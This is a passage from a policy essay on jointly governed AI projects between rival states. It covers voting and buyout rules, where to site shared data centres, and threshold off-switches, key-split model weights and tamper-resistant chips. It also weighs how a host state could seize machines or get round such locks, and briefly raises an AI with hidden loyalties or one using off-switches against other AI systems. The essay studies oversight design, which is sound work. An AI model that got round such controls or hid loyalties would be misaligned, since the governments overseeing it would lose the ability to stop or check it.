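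Iran is a less sympathetic victim because it cancelled orders that Eurodif had built capacity to fill. But a real break is likely to look similar, with each side plausibly claiming that the other broke the bargain first, so a rule that works only when one side is plainly guilty will seldom be useful.

### Urenco and the sealed machines

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands took a different approach with Urenco, which they set up under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. The designs of these fast-spinning machines could also help a country make a bomb. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must agree unanimously on sensitive matters such as transfers of the technology.

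Urenco has plants in all three countries and one in the United States, so no partner depends on a single host as Iran did. Buying its services, or even hosting a plant, does not give a country the centrifuge designs. Staff at the American plant run the centrifuges as "black boxes", without learning how to build them. The French plant that replaced Eurodif's uses the same kind of machines on similar terms.

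An AI consortium could likewise let members send questions to a model and receive answers without holding its weights. They would have less to steal, but they would depend more on whoever kept the machines running.

Requiring unanimity can delay decisions. In the late 1970s, Dutch objections held up Urenco's plan to supply uranium to Brazil, which had signed a large nuclear deal with West Germany. Leaving is also slow. The British government announced in 2013 that it wanted to sell its one-third stake in Urenco, and still owned it a decade later. These delays were tolerable for a business whose plants run for decades, but an AI model may be out of date within a year.

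The Urenco partners are allies, and no dispute between them has been nearly as serious as Iran's break with France. Their arrangement survived Britain's departure from the European Union, but that was a much milder test than sanctions or a naval clash would be.

### Rules for a partner that breaks away

Eurodif's partners had to improvise a separation in court and in hostage negotiations. Rivals could settle most of the terms beforehand.

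A consortium first needs a way to suspend a member's votes without taking its shares. Suspended votes should stay in the total as votes not cast, because removing them would increase the other members' share of the vote. Suppose China has bought 22 of the 23 percentage points for sale and all the equity carries votes. If the others suspend China and drop its votes from the total, the American share rises from 52 percent to 52/78, exactly two-thirds. The United States would gain control over major decisions, subject to the founders' rule, by accusing China of a breach. The founders' rule should likewise remain six of the original nine, and the suspension should end after a fixed time unless independent judges extend it.

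The next rule sets the price at which the other members can buy a member out. If a state pays 10 for a tenth of a project, and the project is worth 400 four years later, the state's stake is worth 40. Under a treaty that fixes the price at cost plus 5 percent interest a year, the state would receive only 12.2, and the others would gain almost 28 by forcing it out. Under a treaty that always pays the current value, a member could take the project's knowledge and then leave with a full profit.

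So the price should depend on who causes the break:

- A member that the others force out without proving a breach receives the current value, here 40. So does a member that leaves because they amended the treaty against its vote.
- A member that simply chooses to leave receives its cost with interest or the current value, whichever is lower. Here that is 12.2.
- A member that has broken the rules receives the lower sum minus the damage it caused.

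Independent valuers would have to set the current value of a stake, and members would have to keep buyout money in escrow, since Iran waited more than a decade for full repayment. Neither dividends nor a buyout can make up for a lost military advantage.

A member whose hospitals or ministries already use the project's models needs continued supply more than a good price. The treaty could guarantee a minimum level of access for, say, twelve months after a dispute begins, preferably from machines in a third member country. Members should also pay for computing power no more than a few months ahead. If Iran had paid in stages as the uranium arrived, France would have had less money to keep.

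I would be naive to expect this guarantee to hold in a war.

 No host will run models for an enemy's army, so the treaty should turn the supply duty into a cash debt once fighting starts.

Withdrawal needs the most care, because a member gains the most by leaving just after a successful training run. A member's notice should not take effect during a run or for a year after it ends. The departing state should also stay bound for several years by the project's secrecy rules and its limit on training. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the danger of an easy exit. It lets members leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

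These voting rules would bind a small investor much better than the country with the most computing hardware. MacAskill's plan puts half of the data centres in the United States. He adds off-switches and divided model weights because he doubts that votes alone could stop the United States from breaking away.

The joint US-China laboratory would be easier to dissolve. Each country would already have its own version of the model and about half the computing power to run it, so neither could take everything from the other. But this also makes the laboratory poor collateral, as is true of any model both sides have a copy of.

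### Spies inside the project

A joint project gives a rival's citizens access to its facilities, so many security officials would reject it outright. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* concludes that a project shared by the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable," citing the risk of espionage and model theft. It gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, the German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets from the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union.

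The Fuchs case is a weaker argument against mixed staff than it first appears. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* itself notes that the Soviet Union also had several Americans spying for it, so a national project would not have been safe either. Urenco's worst leak came from outside the partner states' staff, through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant translating centrifuge documents. He went home at the end of 1975 and applied what he had learned to Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

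The usual response is to divide the work so that each team sees only what its task requires. Hausenloy and colleagues would combine this with background checks, computers cut off from the internet and prison for those who reveal secrets. They would let many countries join the ban on development outside the project but admit few people to the most advanced research. Such measures make recruitment harder and slow research, and mistakes are more likely to go unchallenged when work is secret.

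Compartmentalizing knowledge protects centrifuge designs better than AI models. A worker who knows only one part of a centrifuge can't build the machine, but a thief can copy a finished model whole. Compartmentalization would still protect the training methods and limit how many people have access to the weights.

They also conflict with one of the main reasons for inviting a rival in. If Chinese engineers can't inspect the teams that shape the model's behaviour, China can't check that the model has no hidden loyalty to the United States. The project would have to let inspectors from each side examine those teams' work under supervision, which brings back some of the risk.

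Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, treat leaks between the two countries as a benefit because they want both to advance together. Their position is consistent, since a partner can't steal what it already has a right to, but it does not address sabotage, theft by a third country, or a Chinese engineer who learns about separate American military work from a colleague. The espionage objection is therefore weaker than it sounds for an equal partnership, but it remains strong for any project in which one side means to stay ahead.

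### Whether a joint project should be exempt from a ban

MAGIC would be exempt from the limit on training that its members impose on everyone else. Some supporters of a global limit reject this exemption. They argue that the limit is needed because nobody knows how to control a sufficiently powerful AI, and a different owner wouldn't know either. Governments will want to exceed the limit for their own important projects if it is low enough to be clearly safe, but if it is high enough for the danger to be real, an international laboratory shouldn't exceed it either.

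In October 2025 hundreds of people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement urging a halt to AGI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025). Bengio also co-wrote the *Blueprint*, which appeared a month later. The two positions are compatible if the middle powers' project stops short of AGI, but the *Blueprint* does not require this.

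MAGIC's defence is that it would go slowly. It would first build models no more capable than existing ones, and would move on only after proving them safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. With no competitors, it would have less reason than a company to cut corners. This defence is reasonable if the members would actually stop, but they would have spent heavily on the project and would be under pressure to show results.

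The objection applies more strongly to MacAskill's plan. He wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, and accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in return for more control over when to pause. Yet his draft treaty does not list starting a training run among the major decisions. A general safety policy needs two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could start each run with its 52 percent.

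A consortium that claims an exemption from a limit on training runs should at least require a large majority and the founders' consent to start a run above that limit. If members seriously disagree, the machines should stay idle. Rival members would each want enough votes to block a run. A government secretly training its own model could then use its votes to hold everyone else back, so the rule depends on the members' ability to detect secret projects.

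## Where the shared machines stand

A vote to stop a training run works only if the country that houses the machines obeys it. That country's police can enter the building long before a board of governors can meet. The location of the chips therefore matters about as much as the voting rules, and the published plans differ on where to put them. Bostrom and MacAskill would spread data centres over several countries so that no host could take everything. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few places and monitor them closely.

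### What a host can take

Partners could put all their compute in one partner's territory, divide it among their territories, keep both sides' machines on one campus, or build in a third country.

| Layout | What the host can seize | What it still needs from others | How long the seized machines stay useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in one partner's territory | Everything, including stored models | New chips, spare parts and model updates, unless it makes its own | Three to six years at the normal rate of replacement |
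| Dispersed among partners | Only the part at home | The same, from partners whose own sites still run | As long, but its partners keep renewing theirs |
| Both sides' machines on one campus | Its partner's machines | The partner's software, spares and engineers | Perhaps only months, if nobody else can maintain them |
| A third country | Both partners' machines | Almost everything except land and power | As long as one partner or another supplier keeps helping |

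*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares countries as places to build AI data centres. Chips and other IT equipment make up about 80 percent of the building cost, so most of the value of a seized data centre is in machines that the host could move by lorry and run elsewhere. Electricity should not be an obstacle for a host with a working grid, since it generally costs less than a tenth of what an American AI data centre earns. The guest's engineers would probably go home, but a rich host could hire others.

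Replacement chips are harder to get because very few companies can supply them, and operators normally replace chips and servers every three to six years. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes more than 90 percent of advanced AI processors, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print them. Even the United States, whose companies design most of these chips, would struggle to renew a seized data centre for long without Taiwan and the Netherlands. China makes its own AI chips, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues put its 2025 output at only 1 to 4 percent of America's.

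AI models become outdated faster than the machines that run them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model running in a local data centre falls behind if its foreign developer stops sending updates. A host that took the machines without any of the researchers would have a good model only until newer ones overtook it.

Once a data centre is built, the host state can also impose worse terms on its investors without seizing anything, a problem known as the obsolescing bargain. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns data-centre investors that a state may later change its tax, energy, data or security rules.

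Rivals looking for neutral ground could put the shared machines in the Persian Gulf, but advanced Nvidia chips would still need American export licences. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* credits Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with abundant cheap energy and lighter regulation than in the United States. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, describes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and a deal to let the Emirates import 500,000 of these chips a year. Washington was slow to grant the licences. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, the Commerce Department took until November 2025 to authorise 35,000 chips for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country.

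A joint American and Chinese site in Abu Dhabi would depend on the United States for its best machines. The American rules that cut Chinese companies off from rented computing abroad in November 2026 could also apply to the site. China could offset this dependence only by supplying a large share of the machines itself. The location also carries a risk of attack, as Iran struck Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* argues that the location, ownership and use of overseas AI data centres create security risks that ordinary commercial decisions do not account for.

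### Half the machines at home

Bostrom does not say how much of the compute should be located abroad, but MacAskill's plan for Forethought keeps half of it in the United States. MacAskill argues that this would make the US government more willing to join. He adds that the United States generally has cheaper electricity than the other likely founders and could expand its supply more easily.

If the eight other founders divided their half equally, each would host 6.25 percent of the machines. If the American government broke away, it would control one large block, while its former partners would have to agree on how to run eight small ones. The partners' supply of chipmaking equipment gives them a better way to hurt a defector. MacAskill suggests countries such as the Netherlands could threaten to withhold this equipment to bring the United States into the project, and they could repeat the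 threat after a seizure.

Suppose a joint project has 100 units of compute. Country A hosts 50 and its partners host the other 50, but the treaty lets A use 40 and its partners 60. In a crisis, A seizes the machines on its territory. If the partners' half can run on its own, A now has 50 units instead of 40, and its partners have 50 instead of 60. A also escapes the project's rules, which may matter more to it than the ten extra units.

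But A also loses its supply of new chips. If the machines last five years and their ages are evenly spread, A loses ten units a year. It is back to 40 units in the second year and down to 30 in the third. Over five years it gets 150 unit-years of computing, compared with 200 if it had stayed.

Now suppose neither half works properly without the other, and each side needs six months to rebuild what it is missing. Each side gets only 10 useful units from its machines during those six months, and averages 30 over the first year.

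| | A's compute | Partners' compute |
|---|---|---|
| No seizure | 40 | 60 |
| First year after seizure, halves independent | 50 | 50 |
| First year after seizure, halves dependent | 30 | 30 |
| Third year after seizure, in either case | 30 | 50 |

Mutual dependence turns A's first-year gain of 10 from seizure into a loss of 10, which should make seizure less attractive. It also raises the partners' loss from 10 to 30, which gives A more leverage, because if A can stand its own loss, it can threaten its partners with one three times as large. The losses are more equal when each side hosts what it uses. With 40 units in A and 60 among the partners, each side would lose 40 percent of its computing for the year if its machines ran at a fifth of capacity for six months.

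The loss of new chips also takes effect too slowly to deter a government that expects a few months' lead to settle the contest. With half the machines, A could finish a three-month run planned for the whole project in about six months. Egan also cites research that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given quality about every eight months. If A kept up with the new methods, then two years after the seizure its remaining 30 units could do what would have taken 240 at the start. A would be falling behind its former partners, but it could still build better models than the joint project could have trained at the start.

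The partners would meanwhile be short of sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large data centre takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. So MacAskill's founders would need longer to replace the American half than the United States would need to replace the half they host. Spreading the machines across hosts limits what any one host can take, but it protects the partners much better if they keep spare capacity ready.

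### A few remote sites under one body

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy predicts that governments will cheat on agreements that leave compute scattered, because better algorithms and training methods that link distant sites could let them build dangerous models out of inspectors' sight. If advanced chips are allowed to run in only a few places, inspectors can track shipments from the factory to those places and look for any that go missing.

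An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would start by coordinating existing large training centres and merge them over time into one or a few. All AI research using more than a set amount of compute would have to take place there, and the limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient. The organisation would monitor everything its AI systems exchange with the outside world and share the technology they produce among its members.

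Its constitution would resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which pooled the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours from 1952. Member states would appoint a strong executive for a fixed term, and a parliament could dismiss it. The executive could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safer systems and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. A large enough minority of member states could pause development against the executive's wishes.

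The organisation would hold most of the compute at first. As the situation stabilised, members would regain control over a growing part of it to run approved models. The compute would be divided by quotas that changed over time and gave more weight to population and need than to who leads today.

A member that broke the rules would first lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and in the most serious cases to some of its ordinary computing. Heavier penalties would need more votes. Member states could also act without the organisation, in case somebody took control of it. About 30 percent of them, acting together, could switch machines off remotely, though the author is open to a threshold above half. As a last resort, a state with missiles could decide alone to destroy a site. The sites would be far from cities so that a strike would kill few people.

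The author wants France, Britain and the European Union to start building this system, perhaps with a coalition as small as the Benelux countries, and then press the United States and China to join. France and Britain would make their nuclear forces harder to disable. European governments would also announce in advance, in deliberately vague terms, which AI developments they would treat as threats. If no broad agreement exists before AI automates much of AI research, the author's second choice is an American-led project of democracies that pauses at that point. The author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

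Concentrating the chips makes them easier to count, and neither Bostrom nor MacAskill offers a method as simple, but it also leaves all of them in one or two countries. The proposal's summary doesn't name the hosts, but a plan that begins with the largest existing centres would begin mostly in the United States, which had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. A remote location doesn't protect a site from its host, because an army can surround a data centre in the desert at least as easily as one near a city. If the host did this, the other members would have to switch off or destroy machines that they all rely on.

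It would also be hard to persuade Washington to accept the quotas. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people, so a quota based on population alone would give it about 4 units in every 100. Counting need would raise that figure, but nowhere near the present American share. The author replies that the United States has more to lose from an uncontrolled race, which may be true but may not persuade an American president. West Germany's entry into the coal and steel pool was also an easier case than it looks. West Germany joined while it was still under Allied occupation, and the pool replaced foreign controls on its heavy industry, whereas the United States would be giving up controls of its own.

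A compromise seems better than either plan. With four equal sites in four countries, inspectors would have only four places to watch, and no host could seize more than a quarter of the machines.

### Digital embassies

Under any of these plans, the machines are in some state's territory, but a treaty can at least forbid that state to enter the building. A digital embassy is a secure space in a host country where the guest country's law governs its own data and computing. Estonia, whose government relies heavily on online registers, suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and signed the first digital embassy agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017. It keeps copies of essential state records there so that it can restore them if its systems at home fail. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

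Estonia and Luxembourg needed a treaty to protect Estonia's server room in Luxembourg much like a diplomatic mission, because a server room does not ordinarily count as one. The main protection is inviolability, which means that Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission and may not search or seize what is inside.

The World Economic Forum's 2026 framework for countries negotiating such agreements lists five matters to settle: political commitment, the legal basis, data handling, technical safeguards and daily operation. It recommends encryption with no spare key for any intermediary, a record of every data request the host makes, and a tested way to move the work elsewhere. It also suggests protecting the guest's access for a limited time if demand for computing suddenly rises in the host country. The framework is meant to support treaties and is not binding by itself.

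The Forum also describes a quicker route, in which the host passes a law that lets foreign law apply in certain data centres. Bahrain has such a law and Saudi Arabia has drafted one. The host can repeal that law without asking anyone, so this route protects a rival much less than a treaty would.

Even a strong treaty has gaps, because a host can do a great deal of damage without entering the building. If it cuts the electricity, the servers stop when the backup power runs out. The treaty could require the host to supply power, but the guest would still have no other grid to use. The treaty can't guarantee export licences either, since Luxembourg can't oblige the United States to license new chips for a machine room in Luxembourg. A lack of new chips hardly matters for stored land registers, but it would cripple a frontier data centre within a few years.

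Inviolability does not stop physical force either. Militants overran the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 even though it was legally inviolable, and an order from the International Court of Justice did not free the hostages.

Estonia and Luxembourg are also allies in the European Union and NATO, and Luxembourg has no use for Estonian registers. The Forum suggests that governments begin with trusted political allies. The same legal terms would be much harder to uphold for a Chinese machine room in Texas, full of chips and model weights that the US government badly wanted to examine.

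### Kaesong

North and South Korea shared a manufacturing site despite being enemies. The Kaesong Industrial Complex opened in 2004 in North Korea, a few kilometres from the border. More than 120 South Korean companies employed over 50,000 North Korean workers there to make clothes, electrical parts and other simple goods. The South supplied the machines, materials and electricity, and paid the wages in dollars to the North Korean state.

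In April 2013, during a crisis that followed a North Korean nuclear test, North Korea barred South Koreans from entering the Kaesong industrial complex and then withdrew all its workers. South Korea brought its people home. In August the two governments agreed to keep the complex running whatever the political situation, and set up a joint committee to manage it. The factories reopened in September after being closed for about five months.

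The promise lasted less than three years. In February 2016, after North Korea conducted another nuclear test and launched a rocket, South Korea itself closed the complex, saying the wages helped pay for the North's weapons. The next day North Korea expelled the remaining South Koreans, froze the companies' property and declared the area a military zone. The South cut off the electricity. Managers had hours to leave, so they abandoned most of their equipment and finished goods. South Korea's government later put the companies' verified losses at nearly 780 billion won, or roughly $650 million, and covered part of them.

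By 2023 South Korea was accusing North Korea of running about 30 of the remaining factories without permission. Seized sewing machines can be used for decades and need no updates. Seized AI chips would become outdated much sooner, though they would be worth far more in the first year.

### The International Space Station

The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada have run the International Space Station together since 1998. Under their agreement each partner keeps legal control over the parts it registers, but the American and Russian halves need each other to work. American solar panels produce most of the electricity and send some of it to the Russian side. American gyroscopes normally keep the station pointing the right way, and Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limits. The station's orbit slowly decays, and Russian engines have provided most of the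 boosts that raise it again.

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the International Space Station. At the time, NASA could send astronauts there only by buying seats on Russian Soyuz capsules. A Russian deputy prime minister threatened that Russia would stop cooperating on the station in 2020, but it later agreed to continue until 2024.

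Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a harder test. The head of the Russian space agency warned that sanctions could mean nobody would stop the International Space Station from falling, and in July his successor announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. That same month, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members. Russia has since committed to staying until 2028.

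### Whether mutual need explains the difference

Kaesong's factories needed both Koreas, just as the station needs both its halves, so mutual need alone does not explain why the station survived. The factories could not run without Southern electricity and cloth or without Northern workers, but neither state badly needed the factories. The wages, roughly $100 million a year, mattered to the North, but South Korea cared far more about the threat of nuclear weapons than about the profits.

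A stoppage at Kaesong was also reversible. Either government could close the gates, bargain and reopen them, so closing them was a usable threat. The partners in a space station can't let it drift for five months and then restart it. A partner that stopped doing its work would soon endanger its own crew and might lose the whole station.

America's need for Russia on the space station shrank as SpaceX began carrying NASA's astronauts in 2020 and an American cargo ship raised the station's orbit in 2022. The cooperation went on, so mutual need can't be the full explanation even in orbit. It probably also helped that no host country's police can reach the station, that it has little military value, that Russia's space programme would lose much of its prestige without it, and that three other partners wanted it to continue. Two cases are too few to separate these causes.

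In most of these respects a shared AI site would be closer to Kaesong. It would have a host, its machines could be stopped and restarted, and its product would be central to the security dispute. Making each side supply something essential would still help, provided both governments wanted the product more than they feared the other's use of it. The dependence would also have to outlast the crisis. NASA relied on Soyuz for nine years because a new crewed spacecraft takes that long to develop, but a country that lost its partner's data centres could build its own in two to four years.

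## Keys, off-switches and divided model weights

A treaty can forbid a host's soldiers to enter a shared data centre but can't physically stop them, so several proposals try to make the machines useless to whoever seizes them. These proposals depend on threshold control, a rule or technical device that allows an action only if a set number of key holders agree. The action could be decrypting the model weights or running the chips. Requiring agreement to run the chips gives partners who don't hold the hardware an off-switch.

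### Machines that stop when the messages stop

In Bostrom's off-switch scheme, each of *M* countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to send signed messages to the American data centres at regular intervals. The data centres would keep running as long as at least *N* of the messages arrived. Only the holder of a key can produce its signature, but anyone can check it, so the host couldn't forge a partner's message. Each message would also need a date, or the host could reuse old messages.

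Countries halt the machines by staying silent. The machines run as long as *N* of the *M* countries send messages, so it takes *M* − *N* + 1 silent countries to stop them. In Bostrom's example, any two-thirds of the countries can halt the data centres. With nine countries that means any six, so *N* has to be 4. Five silent countries leave four messages, which is enough to keep the machines running, and six leave only three.

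An off-switch that shuts the machines down when regular messages stop arriving is harder for a host to defeat than one that relies on a stop command. The host could block a stop command by cutting the cables, but with the first design that would also block the messages that keep the machines running. The drawback is that a damaged cable could halt a data centre by accident. If each message keeps the machines running for 30 days, they can keep running through a three-week breakdown in communications, but a host that seizes them just after the messages arrive can use them for almost a month.

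### How many members it should take

Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project would give the leaders of all nine founders access to the data centres' kill switches. This could mean that any one founder can halt the machines, or that all nine must act together. If all nine must act, the United States could block a shutdown, and the switches would fail in their purpose of guarding against an American breakaway. If applied here, the threshold of about 30 percent in the plan to gather compute at a few sites would require three of the nine founders to act together.

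| Who can halt the machines | Messages needed (*N*) | Partners a breakaway US would need | Chance of an unplanned halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | 9 | All eight | 37 percent |
| Any three | 7 | Six | 0.8 percent |
| Any six | 4 | Three | About one in a million |

The last column assumes an independent 5 percent chance that each member will stop responding in a given month, perhaps because it loses its key or has a coup.

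Under the six-member rule, a breakaway United States could keep the machines running with the support of only three other members. Its close allies Britain, Canada and Australia might well agree, and the other five members could not then stop the machines. Under the three-member rule, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands could stop them by themselves.

But making the project easier to halt gives each member more leverage. Under the one-member rule, New Zealand could threaten to shut down the whole project over a trade dispute, and buying it off wouldn't stop the next founder from trying the same thing. It would have to recruit two other countries first under the three-member rule, and five under the six-member rule.

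It makes little difference whether the host holds a key, because it would always send its own message. If the members removed the American key and lowered *N* by one, the eight partners would have the same power as before.

Threshold control offers little to two rivals on their own. With two keys, either each side can halt the machines at will (*N* = 2) or neither can halt them without the other's help (*N* = 1). Neutral key holders allow something in between. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral countries each hold a key, and three keys are needed to keep the machines running (*N* = 3). If one rival seizes the machines, it needs two of the neutrals to keep them running, and the other rival needs two to stop them. A majority of the neutrals decides, so both rivals would have to trust them about as much as they would trust an escrow custodian.

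### Dividing the key to the weights

Off-switches act on machines. To protect the model itself, Forethought would, "if technically feasible", encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

Dividing control of a model's weights is at least mathematically feasible. The simplest approach is to keep the encrypted weights whole and divide the key, a short number that unlocks them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, secret sharing, in 1979.

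Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. A straight line that starts at a height of 7 and rises by 3 with each step to the right reaches 10 after one step, 13 after two and 16 after three. Each country receives one of these points as its share. The countries holding the first and third points can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so it must have started at 7. A country that holds only the first point learns nothing useful, because lines through that point can start at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that hides the key completely from anyone with too few shares.

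Two points determine a straight line, and more complicated curves take more points. A six-of-nine scheme hides the key in a curve that takes six points to determine and gives each of the nine founders one point. Any six founders can recover the key, so any four can block decryption by refusing. The United States would need five of its eight partners to cooperate, the same number it needs for major decisions under Forethought's founders' rule.

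If the same project used Bostrom's two-thirds rule for its off-switch, four founders could keep the weights locked, but it would take six to stop a running model. Setting *N* at 6 would let any four founders do either, and on the earlier assumption, the chance of an unplanned halt would still be only 0.06 percent a month.

Secret sharing doesn't reveal who has used the shares. Six founders could meet privately, recover the key and decrypt the weights without telling the other three. The chips would therefore have to combine the shares themselves and keep a record that every founder can read.

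### What happens after decryption

Chips have to decrypt the weights to use them, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a frontier model. If the decrypted weights reach an ordinary disk, whoever controls the disk can copy them, and the founders can't recall a copy by withholding their shares.

A leak would defeat the off-switch too. A breakaway host could load the stolen weights onto its own chips, which don't need messages from anyone to run. This is a serious problem if the host is the United States, which has far more AI chips than any of its partners.

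The usual answer is hardware that decrypts weights only inside a sealed unit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor" to AI chips. The processor can confirm how people have used the chip without revealing their data, and it can enforce rules, such as a limit on the computing used for one model. An off-switch that waits for signed messages would be another such rule.

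Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that an attacker would need to compromise a large number of chips to train a forbidden model, but may need only one to extract a powerful model.

This difference affects how well inspections work. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If somebody has slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The chance is over 99 percent with 5,000 compromised devices and 0.1 percent with only one. Sampling should therefore protect an off-switch, which a host would have to defeat on thousands of chips, much better than it protects the secrecy of the weights.

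A host also holds the chips, so with skilled engineers and enough time it may defeat any lock. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that enclosures used to verify compliance need only show evidence of tampering, because nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. That standard is sensible for detecting secret cheating, but it gives little protection against a host that has already surrounded the building with soldiers and no longer cares about being detected.

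A lock can be useful even if it eventually fails. Governments would seize frontier compute mainly to gain a lead of months, so a lock that held for a year would remove much of the reward for seizing the chips. A year's delay is worth less for weights that are still usable when the host extracts them.

### How ready the hardware is

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on deterrence between AI powers, names joint off-switches as one way to make a standoff more stable, but doesn't design one. It does describe chips that would need regular cryptographic authorisation to keep working, much as an owner can remotely disable a stolen iPhone. Nvidia's H100 chips already have some of the necessary security features, built for companies that want to keep their data private, and the paper suggests adapting these through firmware, the basic software built into a device. It warns that such measures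 are not meant to be perfectly secure. They are aimed mostly at smugglers, and a great power with thousands of chips would be a much stronger opponent.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" for chips in 2024. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), the think tank says that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also says that early versions may have to compromise on security and support only simple rules. So rivals could probably build a joint off-switch soon, but a determined host might be able to get around it.

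American law is moving towards chips that can prove their location. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to prevent smuggling to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the most popular method, in which a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and the chip sends back proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip must be within about 600 kilometres of the server. Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

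The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026, but accounts of what it requires differ. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the approved version does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which draws on a release from the House committee on China, says that the bill mandates location verification. Neither article describes a compulsory off-switch.

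The Senate later added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final package, which Congress still had to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

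Even if the Chip Security Act becomes law, it will do little for a shared project. The partners would already know where their chips were, and the law would not give foreign governments any keys. The partners could still reuse the part that lets a chip prove its identity, which a joint off-switch also needs.

### The H20 dispute

China has already treated the possibility of an American off-switch as a threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American AI experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature.

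Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its head of security wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and should never have them, because hackers and hostile states would try to take control of the switches. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device to which the US government would have held spare keys. Researchers found flaws in that chip.

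China published no evidence that the H20 could track its users or shut itself down, and Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to deny it. But the suspicion had some basis. Transformer notes that, besides the new bill, the White House had supported exploring location verification in its AI Action Plan that month. Eastland reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has since said "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

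Almost the same mechanism could serve as a safeguard or a weapon, depending on who holds the keys. A chip that needs monthly permission from Washington gives the United States leverage over every foreign buyer, while one that needs messages from four of nine governments could protect those governments from Washington. A Chinese engineer would struggle to tell from the outside whether a chip said to need the four messages also had a hidden requirement for Washington's permission. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so partners who want to restrain the United States would at first rely on American firms for the mechanism.

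Nvidia's objection is strongest against a single master key. A threshold rule answers part of it, because a thief with one key can't halt the machines if halting them requires three members to be silent. But one flaw in the lock's design could still expose every chip that contains it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the related, unsettled question of how to protect an off-switch from human hackers and from an AI system that might use it to shut down other AI systems.

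### Why the Soviet Union could accept launch locks

Permissive action links are locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and they can require more than one person to unlock it. During the Cold War, the United States shared the technology with its main rival, the Soviet Union, to reduce the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). Experts from the two countries already knew each other, which helped. A lack of earlier contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

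The Soviet Union could accept such locks because it installed them on its own weapons and kept its own codes, so the United States gained no power to disable a Soviet missile. A shared AI off-switch would be a much larger concession, since it works only if a foreign government can help to stop the host's machines. The launch locks are therefore good evidence that rivals will share technology that each uses to control its own systems, but weak evidence that either would give the other a veto.

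Locks can also encourage people to take more risks. RAND notes that American officials feared Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it could control them better. Members of an AI project might similarly approve a more dangerous training run because they believed they could stop it.

### Designs that both sides could check

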